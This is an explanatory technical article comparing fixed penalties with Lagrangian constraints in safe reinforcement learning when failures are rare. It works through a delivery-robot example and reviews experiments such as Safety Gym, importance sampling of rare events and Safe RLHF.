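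Zhang and colleagues compared ALaM with seven other methods on eight simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The best-known method for training a multiplier network oscillated badly and ended with lower returns. PID control of a single multiplier partly reduced the oscillations but often lowered returns. ALaM was steadier and had the best overall balance of return and cost. When they kept the quadratic penalty but went back to adjusting the network in small steps, the oscillations increased again, so the penalty alone was not enough to damp them.

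### Guarantees for the final policy

An operator usually deploys the last policy from training, but many guarantees apply to an average over training. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues continues to adjust the Lagrange multiplier after deployment, so the policy keeps cycling and the long-run average still meets the limit. An operator who freezes a single policy needs a last-iterate guarantee, meaning a proof that the policy itself converges.

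The augmented Lagrangian can damp the oscillation for the delivery robot. Suppose c = 1, λ starts at zero, and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ before each update. The best share of fast trips is 0.2 + 0.5 − λ, which is 0.7 in the first round. This exceeds the allowed share of 0.2 by 0.5, so λ rises to 0.5, and the best share in the second round is exactly 0.2. The quadratic penalty breaks the tie between policies, so the robot no longer switches between extremes when λ changes slowly. But the first round's policy still has 7 collisions per 100,000 trips.

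Zhang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for ALaM. The multipliers converge to an optimal solution, and any policy that the sequence keeps coming back to, in a weak mathematical sense, is optimal for the constrained problem. The proof doesn't bound how long this takes. It also assumes that the policy is fully optimised in every round, that the multiplier network can represent any set of multipliers, and that return is concave and cost convex in the policy. Neural-network policies generally don't meet the last condition. In their experiments, they updated the multiplier network only once every 200 policy steps, which approximates full optimisation.

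Belouadah and colleagues assume less about curvature and prove a weaker result. An idealised version of CSPO approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement, but a much better policy may exist elsewhere. The bound on the number of updates grows with the sixth power of the required accuracy, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 64. In their proof, the policy changes much more slowly than the multiplier, as Szepesvári recommended. ALaM instead changes the multiplier more slowly and relies on the quadratic penalty to break ties.

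### Choosing which policy to keep

If the robot trains on real streets, every swing above the limit puts people at risk, however good the final policy is. Stooke and colleagues therefore define the goal as the highest final return with every policy during training inside the limit. None of these methods achieved that in the experiments. An operator who trains in simulation can tolerate the swings but still has to avoid keeping a policy that exceeds the limit. In the repeating cycle with simultaneous updates, a run stopped at an arbitrary moment has about an even chance of ending above the limit.

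One precaution is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. If the share of fast trips swings by 10 percentage points either way, training with a limit of 10% keeps it between 0 and 20%. With this margin, the operator earns an average of about 10.05 per trip instead of 10.1.

The operator can also save policies from several complete cycles and choose one at random for each trip. The expected collision rate of this mixture is the average rate of the saved policies, which is close to the limit. However, the operator then has to store many policies, including some that exceed the limit on their own.

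The operator could also test a saved policy before using it, but collisions are so rare that a policy that exceeds the limit can easily pass. The policy at the peak of the cycle would average about 2.2 collisions in 50,000 test trips, compared with 1 for a policy at the limit. More than a third of such tests of the peak policy would record at most one collision.

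## Learning from events that training hardly ever sees

Training has the same shortage of collisions as testing, because a learning algorithm usually updates its policy after far fewer than 50,000 trips. Suppose the delivery robot updates after every 1,000 trips. Even if it always takes the fast route, about 90% of these batches contain no collision. In those batches, neither a penalty of 5 nor a penalty of 5 million has any effect. A constraint doesn't help either, because the measured collision rate is zero, just as it would be on the slow route. Fast trips still earn 0.5 more, so about nine updates in ten push the policy towards the fast route, however heavily the designer has weighted collisions.

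### How many trips the robot needs

Over enough batches, the few with collisions make up for the many without. With a penalty of 5,000, the loss from collisions averages only 0.5 per fast trip but has a standard deviation of about 50. The standard error, which is the typical error of an average over n trips, is 50/√n. It falls to 0.5 when

n = (50 / 0.5)² = 10,000

After 10,000 fast trips, the typical error in the estimated loss is as large as the extra pay the robot has to compare it with. There is also a 37% chance that the robot has had no collisions. With a penalty of 6,000, the slow route is better by 0.1 per trip. The robot would need about 1.44 million fast trips, with about 144 collisions, to reduce the standard error to half that margin.

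Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe a vicious circle in which a safer policy has fewer failures to learn from. They also prove that ignoring ordinary data can reduce the noise in each update by a factor of at least 10,000 for a 1-in-10,000 event. The proof assumes that ordinary data contribute nothing to the average update and that individual updates are about the same size for ordinary and critical data.

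This doesn't help the delivery robot much. If pay and collisions share one reward, uneventful trips contain all the information about the extra pay. If the operator records collisions as a separate cost, uneventful trips already have a cost of zero, so ignoring them changes nothing. Discarding data also doesn't add any examples of collisions.

### The sawtooth multiplier

Under a constraint, the algorithm also has to adjust the multiplier λ from these measurements. At the permitted rate of 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, 98% of batches have no collisions, and each of these lowers λ by 0.00002η, where η is the step size. A batch with one collision has a measured cost of 0.001, so it raises λ by 0.00098η, or 49 times as much. As a result, λ declines slowly over many batches and then jumps when a collision occurs.

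The step size determines the size of the teeth and how quickly λ reaches its correct value of 5,000. If λ starts at zero and the robot takes the fast route until λ gets there, the averages are roughly as follows:

| Step size η | Fall after a clean batch | Rise after a collision | Trips to reach 5,000 | Collisions on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 million | 250 |
| 250,000 | 5 | 245 | 250,000 | 25 |
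| 2,500,000 | 50 | 2,450 | 25,000 | 2.5 |

With the smallest step size, λ is steady once it reaches 5,000, but the robot collides 250 times before then. With the largest step size, a single collision raises λ by about half its correct value, and the robot then avoids the fast route for about 40,000 trips. This problem differs from the regular oscillation that PID control damps, which occurs even when measurements are exact.

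The operator can smooth the sawtooth pattern by averaging over more trips, but measuring a rate of 2 per 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 100 collisions, or 5 million trips, and the policy may have changed by then. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when cost estimates are delayed, a multiplier that reacts only after a violation can lag behind the policy. It proposes a multiplier that responds gradually to changes in cost instead of switching on abruptly.

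An unreliable multiplier can ruin some training runs and leave others unharmed. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a Lagrangian method on a simulated pendulum with a violation limit of 1%. The best saved policies had violations 7.95% of the time, while the final policies averaged 43.49%. The spread between runs was 48.55 percentage points, so some runs ended with violations nearly all the time and others with hardly any. The paper attributes this to λ failing to hold its value. Because violations were common, the algorithm had far more information for setting λ than the delivery robot would have.

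### Confirming that the rate is low enough

Even when a policy meets the limit, this is hard to confirm. If the true collision rate is p per trip, the chance of n trips in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To be 95% confident that a policy meets a limit of 2 collisions per 100,000 trips, an auditor would need about 150,000 trips without a collision.

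A robot exactly at the limit would have an average of 3 collisions in those trips and would pass the test only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, or 1/28 of the limit. An operator who plans to run this test should therefore train with a much stricter limit. The operator could also extend the test, which would need about 237,000 trips to support the same claim if one collision occurred.

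Sampling has to start again whenever the policy changes. *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about algorithms that improve a policy in many small steps and check its safety at each one. If the danger is rare and catastrophic, each check takes a very large number of samples.

### Sampling rare events more often

Importance sampling makes the rare event common in a simulator and then gives each occurrence less weight. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assume that the simulator produces a rare event with a known probability ε at each step and that the designer can raise this to a higher probability, ε̂. The learner corrects for the change by multiplying what it learns from each step by a weight:

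weight of a rare event = ε / ε̂

weight of an ordinary step = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε̂)

Suppose the simulator raises the fast route's collision rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Each collision has a weight of 0.001, so a penalty of 5,000 counts as 5. The average loss is still 0.5 per trip, but its standard deviation falls from 50 to 1.5. The standard error matches the extra pay after 9 trips instead of 10,000. If pay and collisions share one reward, the weights also make the pay noisier, and the robot needs about 100 trips to reach the same standard error.

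Frank and colleagues' algorithm sets ε̂ automatically, starting at one half and moving it towards the rare events' share of the total value, ignoring signs. With a single reward, the delivery robot's fast trips contribute about 10.5 to the average when uneventful and −0.5 when they end in a collision. The algorithm would therefore settle on a simulated collision rate of about 4.5%, and the robot would need about 84 trips.

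They first tested the algorithm on small random problems in which the rare event had a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step. For every step their algorithm took, the standard method took 2,300, which gave it a 90% chance of encountering at least one rare event. Their algorithm still produced more accurate estimates, averaged over 70 runs.

The second test used a simulated telecommunications network connecting ten cities, in which each link failed about once every 1,460 days. The algorithm made each link fail about once every 54 days and quickly settled on an estimate of how well the network's management policy would perform. The standard method's estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value.

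Both experiments evaluated a fixed policy without trying to improve it. Frank and colleagues also assume that the rare event doesn't depend on the agent's current action, as with a gust of wind. The delivery robot's choice of route can fit this assumption if being on the fast route counts as a state, but a collision the robot could avoid by braking cannot.

Weights can also become very large when a trip has many steps. If a simulator raises a tiny chance of a collision to 10% at each of 100 steps, fewer than 3 trips in 100,000 avoid a collision, and each of those has a weight of about 38,000. The estimate then depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of these trips. Liu and Feng note that importance sampling can become severely inefficient for complex traffic scenarios.

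Without a suitable simulator, a learner can learn more from the bad outcomes it has already had. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replay unusually high costs and rewards more often than ordinary ones. Their method also reuses data from earlier policies, weighting it by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions. It then fits a curve to the highest costs and constrains an estimate of how high costs can go.

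In simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, their method soon brought the average cost within the limit and kept it there for the rest of training. It needed only about 20 samples to fit the curve. But costs in these tasks were frequent and varied in size. The delivery robot's cost is either 0 or 1, so there are no smaller losses from which to predict a collision.

Replaying one collision ten times is also less useful than learning from ten different ones. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, calculate that if different examples give independent information, the average update from ten of them has a tenth of the variance of an update from one.

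### Simulators that look for danger

A simulator can also find different ways for the robot to fail. Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2021), in *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, do this in two stages. In the first, which they call reconnaissance, the agent ignores the reward and learns a threat function, which estimates how much danger lies ahead if the agent takes a given action and then follows a baseline policy. Their simulator can favour rare, dangerous events during this stage.

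In the second stage, the agent seeks reward using only actions whose threat is below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it takes the least threatening one. The threshold has to be stricter than the cost limit, because the agent won't follow the baseline policy afterwards. For a 100-step task without discounting, the threshold is a hundredth of the limit. Maeda and colleagues proved that every policy that follows these rules meets the limit if the baseline policy's threat is below the threshold.

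The experiments used approximations that weaken this guarantee. The baseline policy moved partly at random, and a neural network estimated the threat from one obstacle at a time. If each estimate is correct, their sum is an upper limit on the chance of hitting anything. The training data came from 100,000 starting situations with 10,000 five-step simulations of each, or a billion simulations in total.

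In the hardest task, the agent had to leave a room with eight moving obstacles. Its crash rate was zero, compared with 38% for an agent with a light fixed penalty, 24% for one with a heavy fixed penalty, and 20% for a planner that looked three steps ahead. With 15 obstacles, its crash rate was 2% and the planner's was 45%. Crashes were common for the other methods, so the task doesn't test whether the threat function can detect a 1-in-10,000 danger. Even 1,000 runs without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about 0.3%.

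He and colleagues worked with much rarer failures, starting with a simulated four-legged robot that failed 3.58 times per 10,000 runs. Their method trains a small network to rank situations by risk and uses the rankings to choose difficult terrain more often. It then resamples the collected data to bring the mix of terrain closer to the original, and trains a specialist policy on the resampled data. During a run, the specialist controls the robot when the predicted risk is high enough, and the original policy controls it otherwise.

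| Four-legged robot | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 3.58 |
| Training on randomly chosen terrain, best result | 3.57 |
| The same, with the original policy for low-risk situations | 3.38 |
| Risk-guided training, six rounds | 2.43 |
| The same, after adjusting when the specialist takes over | 1.47 |

Almost half of the total improvement came from the last adjustment, which involved no further training. The two kinds of training also used different settings and amounts of data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of choosing risky terrain. A test on simulated robot arms is a fairer comparison because both versions had the same training settings and the specialist was always in control. After 12 rounds, the failure rate was 2.34% with risk-guided training and 3.36% with random training, but these failures were not very rare.

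Concentrating training on dangerous situations can make a policy worse at routine work. On another set of robot-arm tasks, the specialist alone failed 2.13% of the time, compared with 1.87% for the original policy and 1.40% for the two combined. In the one physical test, a robot arm picked up a banana, and large weights reduced the precision of the results so much that 50 trials gave only about as much precision as 12 equally weighted ones.

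The choice of dangerous scenarios matters too. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), a driving policy trained on replayed traffic had a crash rate of 18.65%. Training with simulated traffic designed to create danger lowered this to 15.95%, and restricting the scenarios to solvable ones lowered it to 14.79%. Selecting scenarios by how much the policy could learn from them lowered it to 11.80%.

A simulator can still miss the dangers that matter most. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, point out that simulators usually vary conditions such as road grip, braking delay and visibility independently, so the combination of a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility may almost never come up. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a simulator that searches for danger may instead exploit a crude measure of it and produce implausible scenes, so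 that better results in simulation don't reduce real risk.

### Near misses as a warning signal

Near misses provide far more data than collisions because they occur a thousand times more often in simulated testing, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). Each near miss also includes a manoeuvre that avoided a crash. The researchers trained a vehicle on both crashes and near misses and measured a 90% improvement in its safety at a test facility. He et al., who build on this line of work, report that the driving method also included a specialist policy for risky moments, so the near misses may not account for the whole improvement.

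The distance between vehicles can indicate collision risk even when there is no near miss. *ScenePilot* (2026) trained a network to predict this risk in driving scenes. Because collisions were sparse, the training signal combined a collision indicator with a term based on this distance.

If the delivery robot had 1,000 near misses for every collision, it would have a near miss on 1 fast trip in 10. A batch of 1,000 fast trips would then contain about 100 near misses, enough to measure their rate to within about 10%. The operator could replace the limit of 2 collisions per 100,000 trips with a limit of 2 near misses per 100 trips, and λ could then be adjusted in much smaller jumps.

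This works only if collisions fall when near misses do. Suppose the robot learns to keep further away from parked bicycles, which cuts near misses on the fast route from 10% of trips to 1% but prevents no collisions. The robot could then take the fast route every time and stay within the near-miss limit, but it would have 10 collisions per 100,000 trips, five times what the operator meant to allow. A penalty on near misses would fail in the same way. A penalty of 6 per near miss keeps the original robot on the slow route, but after the change it averages only 0.06 per fast trip, much less than the extra pay.

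Li and colleagues describe a similar weakness in time to collision, the time left before two road users would collide if they kept the same speed and direction. Many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds left end safely, and researchers disagree about which values signal danger, except when they are very low. Li and colleagues consider such measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity but unreliable for calculating the chance of a crash. Near misses are therefore useful for choosing which situations to simulate when looking for collisions, but they are a poor substitute for collision counts.

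### Remedies for penalties and constraints alike

Importance sampling helps with both penalties and constraints because both depend on an accurate estimate of the collision rate, but only if the samples are reweighted. If the simulator had a collision on 1 fast trip in 10 and the operator left out the weights, a penalty of 5,000 per collision would average 500 per fast trip instead of 0.5. A limit of 2 collisions per 100,000 trips would allow the fast route on only 1 trip in 5,000 instead of 1 in 5.

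Better estimates also make a constraint's multiplier more stable. If the robot takes the fast route on 20% of simulated trips, a batch of 1,000 contains about 20 collisions, each with a weight of 0.001. The measured collision rate is then typically between 1.6 and 2.4 per 100,000 trips, whereas an ordinary batch gives either 0 or at least 100. The operator can therefore use a larger step size without large jumps in the multiplier.

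Searching a simulator for danger also works with either penalties or constraints. He and colleagues included failure penalties when they trained the four-legged robot, while Maeda and colleagues designed their threat function for constraints. The threat function doesn't depend on the reward, so a designer can reuse it when the reward changes.

Neither approach can correct a wrong collision rate in the simulator. Suppose the fast route's real rate is 2 in 10,000 trips, but the simulator uses 1 in 10,000. A robot trained to take that route on 20% of trips then has 4 collisions per 100,000 trips, twice the limit. A robot trained with a penalty of 4,000 takes the fast route every time and has 20, although the same penalty would have kept it on the slow route if the simulator had used the real rate. The operator can detect such errors only on real streets, where the rule of three still applies.

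## What experiments comparing penalties with constraints have found

Most researchers who compare penalties with constraints measure something common, such as a robot's steps inside a marked danger zone, because rare events provide too little data. Their results are good evidence about frequent costs but weaker evidence about rare ones, such as a collision on 1 trip in 10,000. Many of the experiments also don't compare a constraint with a well-chosen fixed penalty, which is the most important comparison here.

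### Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to let researchers test constrained methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot (a simple point, a wheeled car or a four-legged walker) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode. Each combination of robot and task has a sparse and a dense version, which makes 18 environments. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and every step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1.

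For *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the OpenAI team trained five algorithms on all 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. PPO and TRPO, a related algorithm that restricts how far each update can change the policy, received only the task reward. Lagrangian versions of both adjusted a multiplier to meet a limit of 25 per episode. The fifth algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), had the same limit but calculated a new penalty coefficient from scratch at every update. The results below are relative to PPO:

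| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 97% to 98% of PPO's excess cost but lost two-thirds to three-quarters of its return. CPO kept more of the return but left more than half of the excess cost. OpenAI had not expected CPO to control cost less well, because an earlier study had found it better than Lagrangian methods. The team attributed the result to approximations in CPO that were too inaccurate for these harder tasks.

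The results behind the averages varied widely between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return with the point robot but only 5% with the four-legged robot, for which PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero. Without a constraint, the four-legged robot learned to walk and scored well. An agent can therefore meet a cost limit by doing almost none of its task.

None of the algorithms in this comparison used a fixed penalty for unsafe contacts. PPO and TRPO received no information about costs, which amounts to a penalty of zero, so the results show only that a constraint is safer than ignoring the cost. The paper's case against fixed penalties rests on reasoning and earlier studies. The right size of penalty is hard to choose, and a penalty that produces a safe final policy may still allow many accidents during training.

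### Later benchmarks

*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, also found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, followed by methods based on CPO. With robot arms, however, Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task, while hierarchical methods, which add a separate safety layer to the policy, did well on both reward and safety. The hierarchical methods did badly with more complex robots.

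Belouadah and colleagues included several penalty methods in their comparison on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. Among them were IPO, whose penalty grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit, and EPO, which trains a separate network to set the size of the penalty. EPO's average cost was within the limit on eight tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's on five and IPO's on one. However, EPO had a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. With the simulated Ant robot, for example, EPO had a cost of 13.9 and a return of 2,755, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 24.3 and a return of 3,134.

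EPO and IPO, like P3O, need a cost limit, so they are ways of solving a constrained problem. Their results show that a limit can be enforced without a multiplier, but not how a fixed penalty per event would have performed. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) prefer penalizing the excess over the limit because it has fewer settings than a multiplier and the agent doesn't have to wait for a multiplier to adjust. In their grid-world tests, the method worked with a range of penalty sizes.

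*Saute RL* (2022) tested a method that adds the remaining cost allowance to the agent's state and penalises the agent heavily once the allowance runs out. The results for a car navigating to goals include the spread of costs as well as the mean. Here the 99th percentile is the cost that 99% of episodes did not exceed:

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
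| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty on the larger state did much better than the multipliers here. The average task scores of all six methods were between 2.72 and 2.96. PID control had no significant advantage over the ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. These figures come from episodes during training, not from tests of the final policies.

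Sauté's row also includes rare costly episodes that the 99th percentile doesn't reflect. At least 99% of episodes had no cost, but the mean was 0.22, so the costly episodes must have averaged at least 22 each.

### A learned penalty against constrained algorithms

Nangue Tasse and colleagues compared a penalty directly with constraints. They modified PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which the point robot navigates among hazards, so that touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. They trained TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a version of TRPO that learned the Minmax penalty from its value estimates, 10 times each. The constrained algorithms had a cost limit of 0, the best of the limits the researchers tried.

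The three standard algorithms earned high returns but collided relatively often. Their episodes were short, which suggests that they took risky, direct routes. The learned penalty sharply reduced the failure rate but also lowered the return.

Part of this advantage may come from the task ending each episode at the first collision, which caps an episode's cost at 1. A limit of 25, the Safety Gym default, would therefore have no effect, and TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier would fall to zero and stay there. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also ran a comparison with that limit, but that comparison can't test how well a constraint works.

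A limit of 0 avoids this problem and fairly matches the penalty's purpose of minimizing the chance of a collision. But the low cost per episode can still make the multiplier grow slowly. Suppose an agent has a cost of 50 per episode in the original task, and an agent in the modified task collides in half of its episodes. With a limit of 0 and the same step size, the multiplier rises 100 times as fast in the original task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used OpenAI's code for the constrained algorithms. If they also kept its step size, TRPO-Lagrangian's multiplier may have been too small for much of training. CPO recalculates its coefficient at every update, so a slow multiplier can't explain its collisions. However, CPO had already exceeded the limit on nearly every Safety Gym task.

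The theorem behind the learned penalty also requires collisions to end the episode. Nangue Tasse and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original PointGoal1, where the robot can touch a hazard and carry on. The learned penalty still led to fewer unsafe contacts than the constrained algorithms, which had a limit of 25, but the agent struggled to earn reward. Without termination, a robot that spends ten steps crossing a hazard receives the full penalty ten times. The safety advantage therefore doesn't depend on collisions ending the episode, but good task performance may. The constrained algorithms were also trained only to stay within their limit, not to minimize contacts.

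Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a designer can represent a complete ban on violations as a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty. So in the modified task, a large enough penalty and a limit of 0 give the robot nearly the same goal whenever it can avoid every hazard. The experiment compares algorithms for reaching that goal, but it doesn't test a limit that permits some collisions, like the delivery operator's.

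The comparison also didn't test a larger fixed penalty. TRPO lost 1 for each collision, plus any reward it could have earned in the rest of the episode, and this wasn't enough to make it careful. A fixed penalty of 10 or 100 might have worked as well as the learned one.

### Searching for the right penalty

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on video game characters, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured how hard it is to find fixed penalties by trial and error. An agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, and staying off lava and keeping its energy from running out each 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. They tested each agent over 1,000 episodes.

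| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interfered with the task, so every penalty size met that requirement. Lava was often in the way, and most pairs of penalties either failed to keep the agent off it or made the agent bad at reaching the goal. Only two pairs succeeded: 0.1 with 2, and 0.25 with 1. A finer grid might contain a set of three penalties that works, but each extra requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and training the 343 agents already took about a billion steps in total.

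With constraints, the designer states the permitted rates of 10%, 1% and 1%, and training adjusts three multipliers. Roy and colleagues still had to change the standard Lagrangian method. If the agent is slow to learn how to meet a constraint, its multiplier can grow so large that the policy updates become unstable. They therefore rescaled the multipliers so that the multipliers and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. This can leave the main task with almost no weight, so they added success at the task as another constraint. The delivery robot would have the same problem, because a penalty of 5,000 per collision would leave its main reward with a weight of only about 0.0002.

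Ramirez and colleagues' classifier experiment compares the two kinds of tuning directly. Of the 20 fixed penalties, the 14 smallest left the average predicted probability between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. The penalty that came closest to the 70% target gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the constrained runs that reached the target. Part of this gap comes from overshooting the target, since the two classes were equally common and a higher average forces more mistakes.

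The grid also suited step sizes much better than penalties. In the successful constrained runs, the multiplier ended between 1.83 and 1.86, but the grid jumps from a penalty of 1 to one of 2.15, so it skips the right penalty. A step size only has to be large enough for the multiplier to reach its value in time, so many step sizes on a coarse grid work.

In the experiment on removing half of a neural network's parameters, the seven penalised runs took about 57 minutes in total, compared with 8.3 minutes for one constrained run. However, a wrong penalty did almost no harm to training accuracy. All seven penalised networks, including those that ended far from the target of removing half, classified at least 99.96% of the training images correctly.

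Both tasks are supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. The classifier used all 400 examples in every update, so it could measure the constraint exactly. A reinforcement learner has to estimate its cost from a sample of runs, and each policy change alters how often the cost occurs.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalty multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, on several reinforcement-learning tasks. The largest multiplier that kept the return above 75% of its level without a penalty was 1 in a task called DarkRoom, 10 for a car navigating to goals and for a running robot, and 30 for a point robot navigating to goals and for a four-legged robot. Changing only the robot from a car to a point therefore tripled the largest workable multiplier. These differences support the argument that penalties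 transfer badly between tasks. But the paper's adaptive method used the results of the same search to set its step size and the upper limit on its multiplier, so a designer who followed this procedure would still have to run the search.

Multipliers are also harder to tune when there are several constraints. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control with a similar range of settings to the one that had worked well with a single constraint. Only a narrow range, around an integral gain of 0.001, kept the costs reasonably steady near their limits. The evidence that constraints are easier to tune than penalties is therefore strongest when there is one constraint and the algorithm can measure it accurately.

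### Language models

Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues, is an early example of training a language model with a learned cost and an adjustable multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues cite it as evidence that Lagrangian methods work at scale. They warn that under a fixed weighting, a model that should never give an unsafe response may give a few for a modest gain in helpfulness. A limit on average harm can also permit occasional unsafe responses, which is why Chittepu and colleagues' 2026 successor to Safe RLHF constrains the distribution of harm instead. They compared it with Safe RLHF, which also uses a constraint, so their results don't help a developer choose between a constraint and a fixed weight.

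Other successors include Safe RLHF-V, for models that process images as well as text, and SafeVLA, for models that control robots. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO. If a developer subtracts the multiplier times the cost from the reward before normalising within each group, the normalisation limits the effect of a high multiplier, just as it limits the effect of a large penalty. The multiplier could then keep rising without making the model any safer. Normalising the cost separately and then applying the multiplier avoids this.

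A learned cost adds another difficulty when harm is rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, and the cost model flags every harmful response but also 1% of harmless ones. For each harmful response it flags, it also flags about 100 harmless ones. Eliminating all the harm would lower the share of flagged responses only from about 1.01% to 1%, while avoiding harmless phrases that trigger the cost model could lower it much further. Constraints and fixed penalties on flagged responses both have this flaw, so neither can make up for a cost model that is too inaccurate for such rare harm.

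### How often the costs occur

The costs in these experiments are far more frequent than the delivery robot's collisions:

| Experiment | What counts as a cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Unsafe contact | Limit of 25 in 1,000 steps |
| Modified PointGoal1 | Collision with a hazard | At most 1 per episode, but in a relatively high share of episodes for the standard algorithms |
| Roy and colleagues | Not looking at the marker, touching lava, having no energy | Limits of 10%, 1% and 1% of the time |
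| Ramirez and colleagues, classifier | Probability given to the other class | Limit of 30% on average |
| Delivery robot | Collision | Limit of 2 in 100,000 trips |

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, includes tasks with even more frequent costs. In eight tasks where several agents jointly control a robot that has to obey a speed limit, unconstrained training led to average costs of 102 to 981 per episode. In one of these tasks, adding a multiplier reduced the cost from 894 to 0 and the return from 4,260 to 2,423.

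When costs are frequent, a multiplier's updates can draw on plenty of data. In Safety Gym, the point robot's policy is updated every 30,000 steps, and a policy at the limit has about 750 unsafe steps in that time. Many of these are consecutive steps in the same hazard, so there are fewer than 750 independent events. Even so, the delivery robot would need 37.5 million trips at its limit to have 750 collisions. A wide range of step sizes worked for the classifier, but the range would probably be much narrower for the robot because its multiplier would have far fewer events to respond to.

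Rare events also make it harder to search for a fixed penalty. Testing an agent over 1,000 episodes is enough to tell whether it touches lava on 1% of steps, but checking 49 delivery policies against the collision limit, at about 150,000 trips each, would take more than 7 million trips. The search might also not include a suitable penalty. Roy and colleagues' grid stopped at 10 times the main reward. If the delivery grid stopped at 10 times the pay for a trip, its largest penalty would be only about 105, and a robot facing any penalty in the grid would take the fast route.

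Benchmarks with frequent costs therefore make both approaches look easier than they would be for the delivery robot, and it isn't clear which approach benefits more. Some findings should still apply to rare events because they don't depend on how often the cost occurs. For example, each extra requirement multiplies the number of penalty combinations to search, and an agent can satisfy a limit by neglecting its task.

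Researchers could compare penalties and constraints on rarer hazards by modifying existing tasks. Safety Gym lets users choose the number and placement of hazards, so they could train the same robot under limits of 25, 0.25 and 0.0025 unsafe steps per episode, making hazards rarer to match each limit. A policy that just met the strictest limit would take about 25 unsafe steps in 10 million. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same total number of steps, including those used to search for a penalty or tune a multiplier.
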